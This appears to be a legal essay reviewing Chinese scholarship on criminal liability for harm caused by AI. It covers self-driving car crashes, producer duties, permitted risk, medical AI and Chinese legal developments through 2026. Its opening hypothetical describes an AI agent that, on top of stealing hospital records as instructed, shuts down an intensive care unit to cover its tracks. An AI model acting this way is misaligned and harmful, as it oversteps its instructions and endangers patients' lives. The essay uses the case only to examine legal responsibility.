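Wu and Pi would analyze a case differently if an AI system exceeded its instructions. Suppose a man tells an AI agent to steal a hospital's patient records, and the agent also shuts down the intensive care unit to cover its tracks. Wu could apply the rules on accomplices who go beyond the common plan and ask whether the man supervised the agent properly. Pi would have to treat the shutdown as an effect of the man's own conduct and ask what he intended or should have foreseen. Wu's description fits the events better, but a court would still have to answer Pi's question before punishing the man. Otherwise, holding him liable in the machine's place would punish him for something he could not have prevented.

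Wu's criticism of those who would make AI responsible could also be made of his own test, since someone would have to decide when a system has autonomous awareness. A mistake would be less serious under his test, however, because the machine would not face punishment.

Wang Chao (2025), in *人工智能自主性犯罪的法律应对* ("The Legal Response to Autonomous AI Crime"), is closer to Pi. Wang argues that AI crime is not just a future problem, but that there is no realistic basis for recognising AI as a criminal subject and rebuilding the penal system around it. He would use civil, administrative and criminal legislation to control the risks in advance. Yu Chong also wants criminal law to give more weight to prevention. When prevention fails, the state will have to decide whether anyone deserves punishment. Pi's answer is that a producer who refuses to carry out its safety duties can be guilty of a crime.

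## The people who answer for harm done by AI

Suppose a self-driving car kills a woman crossing the road. Nobody in the car touched the controls, and nobody meant to hurt her. Pi considers whether the people connected with such a car could be convicted of existing offences under the Chinese criminal code, and finds that the charges usually fail.

Who answers for the harm depends partly on the car's level of automation. At Levels 1 and 2 the system only assists a human driver, so Pi does not count these cars as self-driving. A Level 3 (L3) car drives itself under limited conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat ready to take over. An L4 car also drives itself only under set conditions, but does not need that person. An L5 car can drive wherever a person could, and may have no driver's seat.

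### The user and the person in the driver's seat

The obvious charge is causing a traffic casualty (交通肇事罪), which applies to someone who breaks traffic rules and so negligently causes a serious accident. The passenger in an L4 taxi only chose a destination, which breaks no traffic rule, and he could not have foreseen the accident. Pi also argues that a user who failed to check the car before setting off is not guilty. In an ordinary car the check is part of driving, and skipping it is dangerous because the same person then drives. If skipping it were enough by itself, a careless bus mechanic would also be guilty of a traffic offence.

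Responsibility is harder to assign with an L3 car. If the person in the driver's seat took the wheel in time to avoid the woman but carelessly hit her anyway, he was driving, and the ordinary offence applies. If he never took over, Pi says the offence does not apply, because failing to take control of a car is not driving it. He might be guilty of another crime, such as negligently causing death, but only if he could have prevented the accident.

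Pi doubts that the person in a self-driving car would often be able to take over when needed. The person cannot predict the system's decisions, and the system hands over control in the situations it handles worst. People who seldom drive also lose the skill. Pi would therefore let anyone who doubts their ability to take over wait until the car has stopped. Pi would not hold someone guilty for taking over and failing to avoid an unavoidable crash. Someone who makes the harm worse would answer for the extra harm, but with a lighter sentence because they acted in a panic.

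Pi accepts that the traffic casualty offence could apply if traffic law imposed a duty to take over. He thinks such a law would be a mistake because it would shift the producer's responsibility onto the customer, and he concludes that L3 cars are suitable for experiments but not for general use. In an article on failed takeovers, *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任*, Yang Ning (2025) relies instead on the principle that people may trust others to do their part. Yang would, in exceptional cases, excuse a safety operator whose trust in the system was reasonable. Pi rejects that principle for L3 cars, since the person is in the seat because the system cannot yet be trusted.

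### The producer and the missing cause

The producer made the car but did not drive it, so the traffic offence again does not apply. The other possible charge is making or selling products that do not meet safety standards (生产、销售不符合安全标准的产品罪). When Pi wrote, China had no safety standard for fully self-driving cars. He expected one to be hard to set, since a strict standard would delay the technology and a lax one would be a "licence to kill" for producers willing to pay compensation. The product offence also requires intent, so it does not cover a producer who was merely careless.

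Even a good standard covers only the car as it leaves the factory. Suppose the car passed every test, then spent a year learning from other traffic to brake late at crossings, and this caused the woman's death. Pi thinks the later learning breaks the causal link between making the car and her death, so the producer should not answer for what the car taught itself or learned from others. He cites a European Parliament committee's remark that a robot's "teacher" bears more responsibility the longer the training lasts. But a car in city traffic has thousands of teachers, none of whom did anything criminal. The passenger is also innocent, and on Pi's view the car is only a tool, so there is nobody to convict.

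Pi argues that this gap does not extend to how a self-driving car handles emergencies. He reasons that the car cannot learn this on the road, because it meets too few emergencies and cannot practise by crashing. The producer must therefore have written the emergency routines in advance, so there is still a causal link between the producer and any death those routines cause.

Other scholars see more scope for holding producers liable under existing law. In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, an article on traffic deaths caused by self-driving cars, Wei Chao (2024) argues that negligence does not require a producer to foresee the exact sequence of events. In Wei's view, a producer that breached its duty of care and created a danger the law does not allow could foresee the harm, and the opacity of its algorithm is no excuse. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, on assisted driving, likewise concludes that producers may be guilty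 of negligently causing death or injury, though not of the traffic offence.

Pi also considers negligence, but he mainly attacks a broad version in which a vague unease about a technology counts as foreseeing harm. He is right that this comes close to punishing people for bad luck. Wei's version is narrower because it starts from a breach of duty. If the producer knew that a car's sensors missed pedestrians in the dark and sold the car anyway, a prosecutor would have little need for a new theory of liability. Pi's case for reform is much stronger when the car was sound when sold and changed afterwards.

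### Necessity and permitted risk

Now suppose the car followed its emergency routine, swerving to save its passenger from a lorry and hitting the woman on the pavement. The producer might plead necessity (紧急避险), the defence for someone who causes harm as the only way to avert an immediate danger. Thomas Weigend would extend the idea behind this defence to programming. He would let a producer design a car to save the larger number of people, and to choose at random when the numbers are equal.

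Pi objects that the producer faced no immediate danger and wrote the routine at leisure, with its legal risks and profits in mind. Weigend concedes that programming means calmly distributing distant chances of survival among people not yet identified, but would still excuse the producer by analogy. Pi answers that a court cannot acquit on an excuse that goes beyond the statute.

The other defence is permitted risk, a danger that the law tolerates because the activity is useful. Eric Hilgendorf argues that selling a self-driving system breaches no duty of care if it kills or badly injures people only in rare cases that it cannot avoid. Chu Chencheng would ask whether the risk is general, socially beneficial and socially accepted. Pi replies that society's acceptance of ordinary cars never excused their makers, and that producers would take most of the benefit here while the public suffered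 most of the harm. He adds that permitted risk limits liability for negligence, whereas a producer writes its algorithm deliberately.

That last argument conflates deliberate design with intended harm. Engineers also design brakes deliberately, and every car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people. Pi's objection is strong when a routine selects whom to hit, but weak when a sensor fails to detect a woman in dark clothes. He also has to accept some permitted risk, because he agrees that a producer that meets the safety standard makes its cars lawfully, although some of those cars will still kill people.

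### Whole-process responsibility

Pi would instead make the producer responsible for safety both when it builds the car and while the car is in use. The producer creates the risk, and it can also control a car on the road, which he says no regulator or passenger can do to the same extent. He calls this the producer's whole-process responsibility (全过程责任).

For the production stage he would keep the offence of making substandard products, but give it a safety standard that covers algorithms. The standard would contain at least two rules that put the public before passengers:

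- A car in danger must not direct that danger at pedestrians or at vehicles travelling normally that are not competing with it for the road.
- If either the passengers or the public must be hurt, the car must not actively sacrifice the public. If it must hurt one group of the public or another, it must not choose between them, and should brake as safely as it can in its own lane.

Under these rules, the swerve onto the pavement is unlawful. The rules are also simple enough to test. Their drawback is that the car must brake in its lane even when that would kill five people and swerving would kill one. Part of Pi's defence is that cars cannot reliably count the people they might hit or judge how badly they would be hurt, but this reason will carry less weight as sensors improve.

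The producer would remain responsible after meeting the standard. While the car is in use, the producer would have to monitor it and enforce Pi's ban on unreviewed changes and independent learning. It would also have to study how its cars handle the road, write better emergency routines, test them, put them through legal review and install them as updates. If monitoring revealed serious danger, or a passenger pressed an emergency button, the producer would have to supervise the car remotely or intervene. China's national classification of driving automation already describes a "dispatcher" who looks after cars without drivers. Pi says only the producer can fill this role, and wants the dispatcher to bring a failing car to safety.

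Under Pi's proposal, a producer that refused to carry out these duties would commit a new offence if the circumstances were serious. Elsewhere he says "serious consequences", which is narrower because it suggests that someone must be hurt first. He also wants a state regulator for algorithm safety, with reviews before and during use, because he does not think the threat of punishment is enough.

The new offence deals with the causal problem by making it a crime to refuse to act on a known fault, so the prosecutor would not have to trace the fault back to the factory. The producer could be prosecuted if, for example, its records had shown for months that its cars were braking late at crossings and managers had shelved the update to save money. If the records showed nothing unusual and the producer had done everything required, nobody would be guilty of the woman's death. Pi's proposal therefore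 narrows the gap in responsibility but leaves some of it open, and he could hardly close it completely without punishing someone who was not to blame.

Another gap in Pi's proposed offence is harder to defend. "Refusing" a duty (拒不履行) suggests that the producer knew about it and would not comply, so a producer that monitored its cars badly might escape liability. China already has an offence of refusing to carry out network security duties, which Yu Chong cites as a way of pushing internet companies to act, but it applies only after a regulator has ordered the company to correct the problem. Pi's 2022 article does not say whether his offence would also require an order. If it did, it would usually not cover the first deaths caused by a new fault, because no regulator would yet have ordered the producer to correct it.

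### Doctors who use medical AI

Pi places more responsibility on the human user in medicine. In his 2021 article, he requires physicians to examine and verify an AI system's recommendations, supervise its operation and take the care expected of a rational physician. He says the standard of care should differ from the one for ordinary instruments, because physicians have difficulty foreseeing and reducing the risks of AI. He also wants clearer limits on what physicians must explain to patients, and says the law should protect patients' informed consent.

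This seems at odds with his distrust of the person in an L3 car, but a doctor reading a scan usually has time to think and is trained for the task. The comparison no longer holds if the system becomes much better than the doctor. *人机协作的法律形态及过失认定* (2025), an article on doctors and medical AI, distinguishes systems that assist diagnosis from systems that lead it. A doctor must not rely too heavily on an assisting system. But if a system is clearly and comprehensively better than doctors and ready for clinical use, the doctor should normally follow it and call in experts when it makes an obvious mistake. Pi's duty to verify suits assisting systems, but a doctor who overruled good advice from a leading system could do more harm than one who trusted it.

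### Whether producers could carry the burden

Yu Chong warns that excessive supervisory duties on developers and operators would hold back AI and could lead to punishing people who are not culpable. Pi shares part of this worry, and says responsibility should match a party's contribution to the risk and ability to control it. The offence he proposes is also fairly mild for a producer that cooperates, since only refusal in serious circumstances is criminal.

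Remote supervision is the more expensive requirement, but local rules show that it is feasible for small fleets. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to Chinese rules on self-driving cars, Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require by default one remote safety officer for each driverless test or demonstration vehicle. With official approval, one officer may supervise up to three. If a car becomes stuck, someone must set out to reach it within 15 minutes. Those ratios would be impractical for millions of private cars, so Pi's scheme would need software to do most of the monitoring and people to step in rarely.

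His ban on learning in use looks worse, because he argues against it himself. Earlier in the same article he says that turning off a car's learning function and relying on the producer's updates would restrict the development of self-driving cars, but he later requires producers to do exactly that. The ban may restrict development less than he feared. A producer can still collect data from its cars, train a new version centrally and install it once it has passed review, so the cars still improve together and only unsupervised changes are lost. A personal assistant that adapts to its user would lose much more under the same rule.

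The scheme fits AI least well where there is no single producer. Yu cites Pi's 2018 article for the view that safety should be controlled throughout the development, supply and use of AI. A car maker can plausibly control all three stages, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, cannot monitor the copies or shut them down. A company may add its own data and tools to the model, and a customer may then give the system a task that neither of them imagined. Yu divides duties among those who develop, deploy and use AI. *容许风险与自动驾驶场景中的注意义务*, an article on permitted risk, similarly divides duties for cars among developers, makers, sellers, users and other road users. Pi could adopt such a division because he ties responsibility to control, but he would have to give up the idea that one producer answers for nearly everything.

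### Zhou Guangquan's theory of negligence

Zhou Guangquan (2026), a professor at Tsinghua University, proposes a way to hold careless producers liable for negligence. In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"), he requires more than mere unease but less than a fairly specific prediction. It is enough to foresee a low degree of danger that cannot be specified in detail. Program designers and product makers, he argues, must gather information about risks and plan systematic measures to exclude them that are reasonable for the technology of the time.

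Zhou, like Pi, concentrates on the people who can control the risk. The two differ over the woman at the crossing if the producer never looked for problems with night-time braking. That failure might not count as a refusal under Pi's proposal, but Zhou's theory could treat the producer as negligent because it neither gathered the information nor planned for the danger. Zhou also accepts permitted risk and the principle of reliance to limit punishment, so a producer with a reasonable plan would have a defence that Pi does not allow. Zhou's approach fits ordinary carelessness better and can apply to several developers at once. But it lacks Pi's definite list of things a producer must do after the sale, and a court would have to work out what counted as a reasonable plan.

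### Chinese law by late 2026

In August 2026 China's legislature began considering a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on self-driving cars. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the car is driving itself. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, explained to China Youth Daily that it makes little sense to look for a driver's fault when the system is driving, which is close to Pi's reasoning.

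The draft does more than assign fines. To avoid responsibility, a manufacturer must prove that the self-driving function was unrelated to a violation, according to the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial guide to the text. The authorities could also assess risks in cars already in use and suspend or recall them. These provisions resemble whole-process responsibility, but they belong to administrative law and were not yet in force. In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer expected the bill to pass after three reviews, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* still listed it as pending on 21 November.

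Safety standards have changed more. On 30 July 2026 China issued its first mandatory standard for L3 and L4 driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard will remove one of Pi's objections to charging producers with making substandard products, but not his objection about intent. A draft also addressed his worry about sudden handovers. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Sharply Tightens Safety Standards for Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, the draft required L3 cars to stop even if the driver did not intervene.

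China has not followed Pi's advice to keep L3 cars out of general use. National Business Daily reports that the first two L3 models received conditional approval in December 2025. It also quotes Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher, who says that when a driver and a car share control, a court may have to establish who was driving in the last few seconds before a crash. Ji wants tamper-proof records and would make the party with more information, usually the car maker, prove more of the case.

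In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases that hold drivers fully responsible after they switch on an assisted-driving system, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). One case, described in AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026), involved a drunk man asleep at the wheel. The cases are consistent with Pi's view that a car with driver assistance still has a human driver. In September the court also issued guidance on crashes involving self-driving cars, but it concerned compensation.

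The new offence Pi proposes would require an amendment to the Criminal Law, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* records no such change up to 21 November 2026. If the woman at the crossing died today, a prosecutor would still have to use existing offences, including negligently causing death.
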